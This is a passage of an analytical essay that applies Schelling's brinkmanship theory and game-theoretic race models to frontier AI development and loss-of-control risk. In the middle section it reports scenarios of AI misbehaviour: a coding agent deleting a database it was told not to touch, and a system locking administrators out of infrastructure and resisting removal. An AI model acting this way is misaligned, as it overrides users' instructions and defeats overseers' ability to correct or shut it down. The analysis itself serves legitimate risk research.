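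Their argument explains how a risk of nuclear war can remain while leaders are in charge, but it doesn't establish how large the risk was in any crisis or that it decided who won. They rely on general psychological research and on examples chosen to illustrate each source of chance, and they don't compare crises in which leaders had more or less control of themselves. Almost any confrontation involves some chance in their sense, so the theory is hard to prove wrong.

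### Caution and compromise

Sceptics say that leaders in nuclear crises mostly tried to reduce the danger. Sechser and Fuhrmann have called the opposite view "the brinkmanship myth". According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the political scientist Dan Reiter reviewed the historical record and found essentially no case in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion. Reiter suggests that leaders recognise and avoid risky tactics.

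Much of the Cuban crisis fits this view. Kennedy started with a blockade instead of airstrikes, and he did not strike back when his U-2 was shot down. Khrushchev kept ships carrying weapons from testing the blockade. Both men sought a deal, and the one they reached gave each something. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, so Khrushchev may have expected to lose the missiles whatever he did. *Threading the Needle* holds that a state can coerce a nuclear rival with limited conventional force if it also has a strong nuclear force for retaliation. The United States had both in 1962, so on this account it could have succeeded without a greater tolerance for danger.

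Defenders of the theory can answer, as Powell does, that cautious leaders may still practise brinkmanship. A government that takes a dangerous step has still created a risk, even if it then works hard to prevent an accident. Compromise can also result from pressure, because two governments may accept terms that they would have refused a week earlier, when the danger seemed smaller. The settlement over Cuba came one day after the worst incidents. Pauly and McDermott add that scholars who find little brinkmanship are looking for it in the wrong place, since chance can be present even when leaders are trying to stay in control.

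This makes it possible, but not certain, that shared danger affected the outcome. On 27 October Khrushchev also had reason to fear that Kennedy would soon order a deliberate attack on Cuba. That fear would explain the timing of the deal as well as fear of an accident would.

### Raising the risk on purpose

There is better evidence that leaders thought of shared risk as a tool. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy sent NATO's supreme commander, Lauris Norstad, instructions that Pauly and McDermott quote. The options included conventional air operations to "show the Soviets visibly higher risks of nuclear war" and a few nuclear strikes to demonstrate the will to use the weapons. Kennedy acknowledged that the allies would only partly control how a nuclear exchange developed. The plan was very close to Schelling's theory, but it was for a war over Berlin that did not happen.

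In October 1969 Richard Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers armed with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, hoping to push North Vietnam into making peace. He also told his adviser Henry Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control. The operation created a real danger of accidents. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two of the aircraft flew so close together that an official report called the operation unsafe.

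The tactic failed. A North Vietnamese official later explained that his government had recognised that Nixon was pretending to be mad, and had noticed that American troops were leaving Vietnam, which made his threats weaker each month. Convincing the North Vietnamese might not have helped either. A government that believes its opponent is truly mad has little reason to give way, because it can't expect him to stop once he has what he wants.

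Leaders have planned to raise a shared risk to coerce a rival, and Nixon did it. The Cuban missile crisis is still the strongest candidate for a case where this worked, but historians can't tell how much of the outcome was due to the fear of losing control rather than to American military strength or the deal to remove American missiles from Turkey. They also can't say how close any of these crises came to disaster, since none ended in nuclear war.

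## Does AI development create the right kind of risk?

Nuclear crises lasted days or weeks, and most of the added danger went away when they ended. Danger from frontier AI would build up over years, as developers train more capable systems and people hand them more work. Whether rivals could use that danger to pressure each other depends on how the chance of disaster changes with each advance and how it changes when one of them stops.

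### Three shapes of danger

Imagine that AI capability rises in ten equal steps, and that people lose control at one of them. If everyone knows it is the seventh, the first six are safe and the seventh is fatal. Rivals can race through the first six and stop, and none of them can frighten the others by taking one of those steps. This is like a cliff with a visible edge, which Schelling rejected as a picture of brinkmanship. A rival could only threaten to take the seventh step on purpose, which is no more believable than threatening all-out war. If rivals can't tell exactly how far they have come, a little risk returns, but only near the seventh step.

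Now suppose that nobody knows where the line is, and that it is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps. The first step carries a 1/10 chance of disaster. If nothing happens, nine possible places remain, so the second step carries a 1/9 chance. As long as disaster hasn't happened, the chance keeps rising, to 1/8 at the third step, 1/6 at the fifth, 1/2 at the ninth and certainty at the tenth. The cliff's line is as sharp as before, but people who can't see it face more risk with each step, as they would on Schelling's slope, which gets steeper on the way down.

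The slope steepens this much because the example assumes there is a line somewhere. If there is a 1/2 chance that no line exists, and the other 1/2 is split equally among the ten steps, the hazard starts at 1/20 and reaches only 1/11 at the last step. After five safe steps, the chance that no line exists has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, yet the sixth step is more dangerous than the first was. If the line most likely lay near the beginning, the hazard could fall along the way. How steep the slope looks therefore depends partly on what people believed before they set out.

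With a continuing hazard, the cumulative chance of disaster rises over time even if AI capability stays the same. An AI system already in use might fail badly in any month, much as Schelling's black box might produce an unlucky number on any spin. If the risk is 1 per cent a month, the chance of disaster is about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and about 45 per cent over five years.

Climate economists use the same calculation in continuous form, P = 1 − exp(−H), where P is the total chance and H is the hazard added up over time. No study had directly measured the hazard of triggering a climate tipping point, so *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) derived a yearly rate from assessments of the total chance by 2100. Experts disagree too much about the total chance of losing control over AI for this method to settle the yearly rate.

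### What a safe step shows

A developer that makes its AI more capable without triggering a disaster learns that the unknown danger threshold is higher than its current level. If crossing that threshold is the only danger, the developer can stay at that level indefinitely without further risk. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) describes the same pattern for someone who draws down a natural resource without knowing how low is too low. They risk crossing the tipping point, and learn more about where it is, only when reserves fall to a new low. In AI, the equivalent of a new low would be a system more capable than any before it.

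With a continuing hazard of 1 per cent a month, a month without disaster does not make the next month any safer. If people don't know how large the hazard is, survival is mildly reassuring, because a long quiet spell is more likely when the hazard is small. But if the hazard is initially thought equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent a month, a year without disaster raises the probability of the lower figure from 50 per cent to only about 62 per cent.

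The shape of the risk also affects how far a contest can go. Suppose the side with a critical risk of 20 per cent feels sure before every step that one more will make the rival quit. On the ten-step cliff it will take each of the first five steps, because even the fifth carries only about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. If it is wrong about the rival every time, it will have run a total risk of 50 per cent after those five steps. It breaks even at the sixth step and should refuse the seventh, so the rising risk eventually stops it. At a constant 1 per cent a month, the risk would never stop it, because each extra month looks no riskier than the last.

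### Degrees of losing control

Early writers on AI safety mostly pictured the risk as a line, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), with a sufficiently capable system either staying under human control or not. Newer work allows for partial and slow losses of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a more important one, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses.

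Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tried to sort out what people mean by the term. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they drew three degrees:

- *Deviation* is a small failure that people can easily contain. One AI coding system, for example, wiped a company's database after users had told it to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a threshold that the US government has used for national-level events.
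- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The other four belong here.

These are degrees of damage, not of probability. The twelve scenarios show what writers have imagined in detail, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of them is. A world with many small failures could still contain a hidden threshold beyond which the worst outcome suddenly became likely.

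The degree of loss of control matters for Schelling's first condition, that the disaster must hurt both sides. Strict loss of control can start in one country and destroy the rest, so every rival has reason to fear it wherever it begins. A bounded failure might mostly hurt the country where it happened, and its rival might even gain. The risk of a power cut in California, for example, puts little pressure on the Chinese government.

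Stix and colleagues also call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to tell when it happened. They expect society to drift into what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have enough ability, access and permission to cause a disaster through misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. Society could enter this state without anything happening at first, but from then on "every deployment is a roll of the dice", as is every change in a system's abilities, permissions or surroundings. On this account, the threshold is unknown, and the risk of disaster continues after society crosses it.

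Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of control unless the chance of a trigger is zero. That is too strong, because the total risk can stay low if the yearly chance falls quickly enough. A constant chance of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. But if better safeguards halve it every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total never exceeds about 2 per cent, however long the period. Reducing the chance quickly enough is difficult, but much easier than eliminating it. Stix and colleagues themselves recommend layers of testing, monitoring and restricted access to prevent a disaster.

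There is also no agreed line at which everyone could stop. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape control, how much of each it would need, and how they would combine. Companies have set some thresholds themselves. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Companies use these thresholds to decide when to take more precautions, and they may lie well before or after the point of real danger.

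### AI that builds its successors

The best candidate for a recognisable line is the moment when AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think that starting such a process at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control, and that people might get only one attempt.

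If they are right, somebody would take the dangerous step knowingly. The race would then be more like the visible cliff, with rivals advancing safely until one decided to jump. But nobody knows how dangerous that step would be. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Calculations suggested the real risk was lower, so the test went ahead. There is no comparable calculation for an intelligence recursion, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers can't repeatedly test its later stages without risking the disaster itself.

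The same three writers also describe slower routes. Companies and armies could hand one decision after another to AI systems because rivals that did so were faster, until switching the systems off became too disruptive. One person could also release a dangerous AI agent on purpose, a hazard that continues once such agents exist.

Evidence from 2026 shows AI gradually taking over AI research. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's own measurements in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, and helped people with more than 90 per cent of it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on, though the gap was narrowing.

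AI research could speed up suddenly even if its automation advances gradually. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. If they have to do only a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. If they do none, only computing power and the time that experiments take limit the pace. The last few per cent of automation could therefore speed up research far more than the first ninety.

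Estimates differ on how close that steep part is. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that an internal model, Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a lower guess, that progress would double if people's work went about five times faster, in which case a real fourfold speed-up would nearly be enough.

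Outsiders might not notice if AI began to speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a workshop where some experts expected rapid automation of AI research and others expected an early plateau. New data may not settle the disagreement, because each camp interprets the data through its own assumptions about how research works. Participants also considered whether AI research could speed up enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it. Such a hidden advance would be dangerous but would put no pressure on a rival, just as the torpedo on B-59 put none on Kennedy, who did not know about it.

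Capability is also only half of the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gap

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that matters and C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. It can also widen while capability stands still, if people cut back on supervision or come to trust the systems too much. The equation has no units and doesn't show how wide a gap would be fatal.

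On present evidence, AI carries both an unknown threshold ahead and a continuing hazard from systems already in use. This combination is close enough to Schelling's slope to satisfy two of his conditions, that danger rises by steps and that nobody fully controls the outcome. The rise need not be smooth, however. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* covers the possibility that weaknesses accumulate slowly until they reach a trigger point, when control is lost all at once.

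### What happens when one side stops

Schelling's fourth condition is that giving way must end the danger or cut it sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each add a risk of 1 per cent a month by pushing forward, and that models already in use add another 0.5 per cent. The total is 2.5 per cent a month, or about 26 per cent over a year. If one developer stops, the yearly risk falls to about 17 per cent, so that developer loses the race and still faces most of the danger. If both stop, it falls to about 6 per cent.

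This weakens the pressure to concede. In the formula for critical risk, conceding brought complete safety. Let q be the chance of disaster that remains after conceding, and let p cover all the danger that comes with holding out, including any that follows victory. If winning is worth 1, conceding 0 and disaster −D, the critical risk becomes

p* = (1 + qD) / (1 + D)

The side with D = 9 will accept a total risk of up to 10 per cent when q is zero, as before, and up to 19 per cent when q is 10 per cent. It is no more willing to take risks than it was, since it would face 10 of those 19 percentage points even if it conceded. But it will now stay in a contest at a total risk it would once have refused, because leaving would no longer make it safe. A risk gives a side reason to concede only to the extent that conceding would reduce it.

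One developer's withdrawal might help indirectly if the other used its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would. But the remaining developer could also keep going at full speed, and a third might take the place of the one that left. The world could even be worse off if the more careful developer withdrew.

Existing models also remain usable after development stops. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it, and removing one from a hospital or power grid may be very expensive. An existing model can also become more dangerous without further training if developers or users give it new tools and permissions. Anthropic expected major changes even if AI stayed at the level it had reached by mid-2026. In its first weeks of use, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software, faster than people could fix them. Defenders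 benefit from finding such weaknesses first, but an attacker with a similar model could find the same ones.

Even so, a halt would remove the danger of crossing an unknown threshold with a new system, and it would give people time to repair software, restrict permissions and learn how existing models fail. The remaining hazard could then fall month by month. Reducing it is harder during a race because each new model brings new faults. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic fears that if AI systems built their own successors, occasional misaligned behaviour might multiply and become harder to explain, until people could no longer control the systems.

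A concession therefore reduces the danger enough only if both sides stop. One developer or country could still give in on the terms, for instance by accepting inspections it had opposed or a limit that suits its rival better. But the rival would have to stop too, and the side that gave in would have to believe the rival had stopped. Any other serious competitors would have to stop as well.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

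When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy had nothing more to gain from prolonging the danger, so he had reason to stop too. The winner of an AI race would gain a great deal by continuing, because more capable AI is both the prize and the source of the danger. Demanding that the other side drop out therefore means demanding that it accept defeat and keep living with the risk.

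Much of the extra danger in the Cuban missile crisis came from two armed forces meeting at close range, where each could easily misread the other. That danger fell when one side pulled back, although nuclear weapons remained and an accidental war was still possible. By contrast, a laboratory can lose control of an AI system even after all its rivals have left the race.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. These include that AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a narrow military tool, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies and other non-state groups do much of the work, and that AI's future course is uncertain. All of these differences make brinkmanship harder. A new model might be a move against a rival or just a product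 for sale, and the rival may not be able to tell which. If the most dangerous work happens out of sight, the rival can't tell that the risk is rising.

Hatz still finds the nuclear comparison useful because it gives researchers a language for strategic problems, and because it is worth knowing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Schelling's theory helps in this way by directing attention to who can end a shared danger. With AI, one government acting alone seldom can. Kennedy could order his own ships to turn round, but a president who wanted to halt frontier AI would have to stop several companies whose models thousands of businesses already used, and would then still need Beijing to do the same.

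## When would rivals who share the danger stop?

If no developer can end the danger alone, each has to guess what the others would do if it stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why rivals who would all rather stop might keep going. Unlike the governments in crisis-bargaining models, the firms in their model have no dispute to settle and advance because they gain from it.

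### Two firms and one danger

In the model, two identical firms improve a technology at the same fixed speed. Each decides only when to stop, and a firm that stops can never start again. It keeps earning money from what it has built, but earns less if its rival pulls ahead. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard drops to zero, because only advancing is dangerous. Both firms know how large the hazard is, but not when a disaster would strike.

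A disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so D is zero in the formula for critical risk. A firm that could double its profits with one risky advance would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of disaster, because it has as much to gain as to lose. A firm that also cared about the people a disaster would kill would stop sooner.

A small step that raises all future profits by 1 per cent is worth taking if it carries less than a 1 per cent chance of losing them all. A firm whose rival has already stopped should therefore keep advancing until the chance of losing everything from a further step is as large as the percentage gain in profits.

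### If each firm sees the other stop

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm knows at once when the other has stopped, the technology ends up between two levels. A monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never started, would stop at the lower level. A firm would stop at the upper level if it kept wrongly assuming that its rival was about to stop advancing. Such a firm expects each step to put it further ahead, but its rival is taking the same steps.

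The upper limit holds because a firm that reaches it can end the race by stopping. At this point, another step isn't worth the danger even if the competitor stands still, so when the rival sees that the first firm has really stopped, it stops too. The first firm foresees this. It also knows that going on wouldn't be worth the danger even in the best case, where the rival stands still. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, each stopping because it can foresee that the rest will follow.

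In the model, a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance and may strengthen it. The last firm to stop therefore goes at least as far as a monopolist would, which sets the lower limit. The two firms can't stop together before the upper limit, because either would gain by going a little further than the other.

One of the paper's examples shows how much competition can add to the danger. The market open to a firm grows with its technology, and the firm that is ahead takes a larger share of the customers. When the two firms are level, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8 per unit of technology, of which 0.3 comes from the larger market and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially, reaching 0.8 after about 3.5 units, which is the upper limit. A monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units, because it already has most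 of the customers. The total chance of disaster is about 44 per cent by the monopolist's stopping point and 78 per cent by the upper limit.

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both firms continue to the upper limit and stop together. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values to illustrate the theory, not to describe AI. Still, in this example, two firms with perfect information about each other run a race that is more likely than not to destroy them. They continue because each small step is worth its added risk, and the risks they have already survived no longer affect the decision.

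The firms don't always stop together. If a small lead wins a large share of the market, one firm may stop early and let the other go somewhat further, with both stopping below the upper limit. Once its rival has stopped, the leader soon has nearly all the customers and little reason to continue, so the first firm's early stop also makes the leader stop sooner. Because the firms are identical, either could stop first, as long as both expect the same one to do so.

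All of this depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. An appendix to the paper considers a hazard that stays at its peak level afterwards, as it might if systems already in use could still fail. What then matters is how much the next step would *add* to the hazard, since a firm will have to live with the existing hazard whether it stops or not. The upper limit becomes the point where the rate of profit growth falls to

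λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast it rises with each unit of technology, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. In the example above, the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, so this fraction can never exceed 0.4. Two level firms still gain 0.8 from progress, so the upper limit disappears, and the theorem no longer guarantees that they stop anywhere. Since frontier AI seems to carry both kinds of hazard, the reassuring half of the result may not apply to it.

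### When the news arrives late

A company can announce that it has stopped, but its rivals may need a long time to confirm it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay and is always correct. Until it arrives, a company can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still racing.

A firm that stops first now pays for it twice. Its rival keeps improving and takes its business, and the hazard continues until the rival notices and stops too. To isolate the effect of the delay, the paper uses a case in which both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Measured in multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing for ever is worth about 1.2. The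 formulas in the paper give these values for the courses in between:

| Average delay | Stopping first, if the rival stops on hearing of it | Carrying on beside a rival that has stopped, until the news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units of time | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 |

With an average delay of more than 15 units, stopping first is worth less than racing for ever. If each firm expects the other to race until it hears otherwise, neither has a reason to stop, and disaster is certain in the end. Stopping together remains possible, but only if both expect it. With a shorter delay, a firm gains by stopping even if its rival is sure to race until the news arrives, so endless racing can't last. The critical speed of news, in signals per unit of time, is

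rα / (λ − α + β)

where α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. With the numbers above it comes to 1/15.

That standard is very easy to meet. In this example, a race lasts only one unit of time, on average, before disaster strikes. At the critical speed, the news has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, and a firm is still just willing to stop because a world in which both have stopped is worth so much more than the race. If the technology is more dangerous, firms will stop even with slower news. They need faster news if progress brings larger rewards or if they care less about the future.

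Faster news doesn't get the firms to stop at once, however. In every row of the table, the firm that stops second does better than the firm that stops first, since it gets ahead during the delay. Each firm wants the race to end but wants the other to stop first, so they fight a war of attrition past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Quitting now ends the danger only when the other firm finds out, whereas in the war of attrition described earlier it ended the danger immediately.

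How long the firms hold out depends on the delay. With an average delay of 0.1 units, going second is worth only about 0.63 more than going first, while each unit of shared racing destroys about 7.5. About 0.08 units of extra racing would use up the advantage, so neither firm can sensibly wait long. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. Even a short overshoot can matter when the hazard is high, since at a hazard of 1, an extra 0.1 units of racing carries about a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

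### A rival that might never stop

Fast news doesn't help if the rival would ignore it. The second force that can carry firms past the upper limit is doubt about whether the other would ever stop. Each firm now thinks its rival may be rational, with the profits and dangers described above, or may be a type that never stops. Economists call the second type "crazy", though a company whose leaders saw no danger would behave the same way. The July version of *Racing to Ruin* called the two forces transparency and trust.

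Rational firms could still both stop on a date that each expects, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. If they rely on a date, either firm may be tempted to continue until it has confirmed that its rival stopped on time. If one firm stops first, its rival may never follow, and the firm that stopped would then lose ground while the danger continues.

With the numbers in the table and an average delay of 2 units, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational. Below about 9 per cent, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, stopping together immediately and racing for ever are both equilibria for rational firms. Above 17 per cent, a rational firm gains by stopping first if its rival is too likely to hold out, which limits how long the two can race. At 50 per cent, for example, two rational firms have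 at most about a 4 per cent chance of racing for ever.

Firms need little trust in each other in this example because the technology is so dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, each would need to put the chance that its rival is rational above about 38 per cent to escape certain ruin. The trust also has to be justified. If each firm has a 90 per cent chance of being rational, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one is not, in which case disaster follows whatever the other does.

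When rivals barely trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm even though a large one would help. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news of the rival's actions takes 3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can stop together on a date both expect. If the average delay falls to 1 unit, confirmation would come so soon that each firm would rather wait for it than stop on the date, and in every equilibrium they keep racing until disaster. If the delay falls to half a unit, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first, because a rational rival would respond quickly.

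### Pausing, restarting and hidden models

Real AI companies can pause and start again. It is convenient to assume instead that a firm stops for good, because a rival that learns of the stop then has nothing more to worry about. A second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption and lets firms change speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no hazard while the most advanced firm is level with or behind safety research. If the firm gets ahead, the hazard begins, and it continues even during a pause until safety research catches up.

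The two main patterns of behaviour are racing, where both firms go at full speed, and what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, where both keep pace with safety research. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can hold, and both firms would prefer pacing. Above 1, pacing can hold but racing for ever can't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

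So a smaller hazard can lead to a worse result. At a constant hazard of 0.4, these firms would race forever and disaster would eventually be certain, while at 1.2 they could keep pace with safety research and run no risk. Faster safety research also helps, because firms that wait for it give up less. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of racing speed, the two cut-offs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

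Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and a rival may see only the released ones. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead until its rival notices and starts racing too, and that lead is permanent. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. In the example above, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest delay pacing can survive about seven times as long. When the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

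### Learning how capable the rival is

These results favour openness about what rivals are doing, but openness about how capable they are is more complicated. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each starts with some research capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The state with more capability left is more likely to win, and the winner's choice of safety determines the chance of a disaster that harms both. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at something in between, which falls as enmity grows.

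Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees that cutting corners won't close the gap and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. States that discover they are close cut safety sharply, because a little extra performance could decide the race. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If enmity is also 0.9, so that a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, a leader 0.9 ahead in capability takes every precaution. A leader 0.45 ahead accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and one 0.09 ahead accepts 90 per cent.

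Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance produces victory. When enmity is high, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer below a decisiveness of about 6 and secrecy is safer above it. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Openness therefore makes the race safer early in a new field, when luck matters a lot, and more dangerous near the finish, when everyone knows the next step and who is close to taking it. When states don't know even their own capabilities, they take no more risk, and usually less, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

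The historical cases are less convincing than the model. The United States learned from Sputnik in October 1957 that it was slightly behind in space, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. That fits the prediction for close rivals, but a satellite race carried little risk of a shared disaster. The missile race fits more loosely, and it gives the model little support because the model can accommodate two different accounts of Soviet behavior. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built their own at speed, but learned in 1961 that they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. In the paper's 2023 draft, Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead. In the published version, *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), they exaggerated their arsenal to discourage the Americans, and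 the plan backfired.

Whether a wide gap makes a race safer depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising this line of work, say that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. This is because a bitter enemy has less to lose when it is falling behind.

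Emery-Xu's states choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding. The published article acknowledges that information could do more good where rivals can make agreements and adjust to each other's behaviour. The two results also concern different facts. Confirming that a rival has stopped gives a firm a reason to stop, while learning that the rival is only just ahead may give it a reason to hurry. An inspector who could verify a pause without revealing exactly how good each company's models were might provide most of the benefit and avoid some of the danger.

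### How close is this to brinkmanship?

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* fit Schelling's description in several ways. They share a disaster that nobody would choose, they approach it gradually, and past a certain point each keeps going only because the other might give in first. By assumption, the danger also ends when both have stopped. The late stage of the race is therefore a competition in risk-taking, with each side waiting for the other to find the risk too great.

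But neither firm is trying to frighten the other. Each firm makes no demands and can't raise or lower the danger, because it chooses only when to stop. For most of the race, it advances because it gains from each step, and it would do the same if its rival couldn't see it. Someone who rocks a boat to make a companion row has no reason to do it unseen, whereas this race continues partly because the firms can't see each other's advances.

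Resolve also plays a smaller role. The firms are equally willing to take risks, so the one that stops first need not be the more fearful. If they differed in this willingness, the formula for the critical speed of news suggests that the firm that cared less about the future would need faster news before it would stop first. Caring less about the future is a kind of resolve, but neither firm gains by exaggerating it, because a firm that convinced its rival it would never stop could destroy the trust that both need to stop.

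The second model contains something closer to a threat. When pacing and racing are both possible, firms can sustain pacing if each is ready to race for ever once the other speeds up. This is deterrence through shared danger, since the punishment exposes both firms to disaster. The threat is credible without leaving anything to chance, because once one firm is racing, the other does best by racing too. If the hazard is above the range where that is true, a threat to race for ever would be as empty as a threat of all-out war, but the firms would no longer need it, because the hazard alone would be reason enough to keep pace with safety research.

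## Would fear of catastrophe restrain a race for a decisive prize?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn a little more with each advance, and a high enough hazard makes them slow down or stop. A race between governments may go differently if the first to build a powerful enough AI would gain a decisive advantage. Researchers who have modelled such a race disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would slow it. Some describe it as *preemption*, in which each side moves early only because its rival would otherwise move first, and they conclude that fear makes no difference. Others describe a coordination problem, in which enough fear makes each side willing to stop if it expects the other to stop too. Both descriptions include a large prize and a shared catastrophe, and they differ mainly over what a government should expect to happen if it waits.

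### How the danger cancels out

The starkest preemption model comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two governments compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. The game ends when one of them, the leader, deploys it at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise people lose control of it, and both sides suffer damage D. On average, the two can expect:

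Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a government compares leading with following, it subtracts one line from the other and the damage drops out. Leading is better once V exceeds

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This threshold depends on the chance that the AI is safe, but not on the size of the disaster. Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 1 and the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A government prefers leading to following if the AI is worth more than 1.25, whether the disaster would cause a loss of 10 or 10 million.

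A government with no rival would ask whether deploying the AI was better than leaving it alone. For that government the damage counts in full, and it breaks even at

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

With the same numbers, V_S is 26.25 if D is 100 and 251.25 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because governments in it deploy an AI even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed one. For example, if the AI is worth 10 and D is 100, the leader expects −13 and the follower −20, while both would get zero if neither deployed. A government that is sure its rival is about to deploy will choose to be the leader, because −13 is better than −20.

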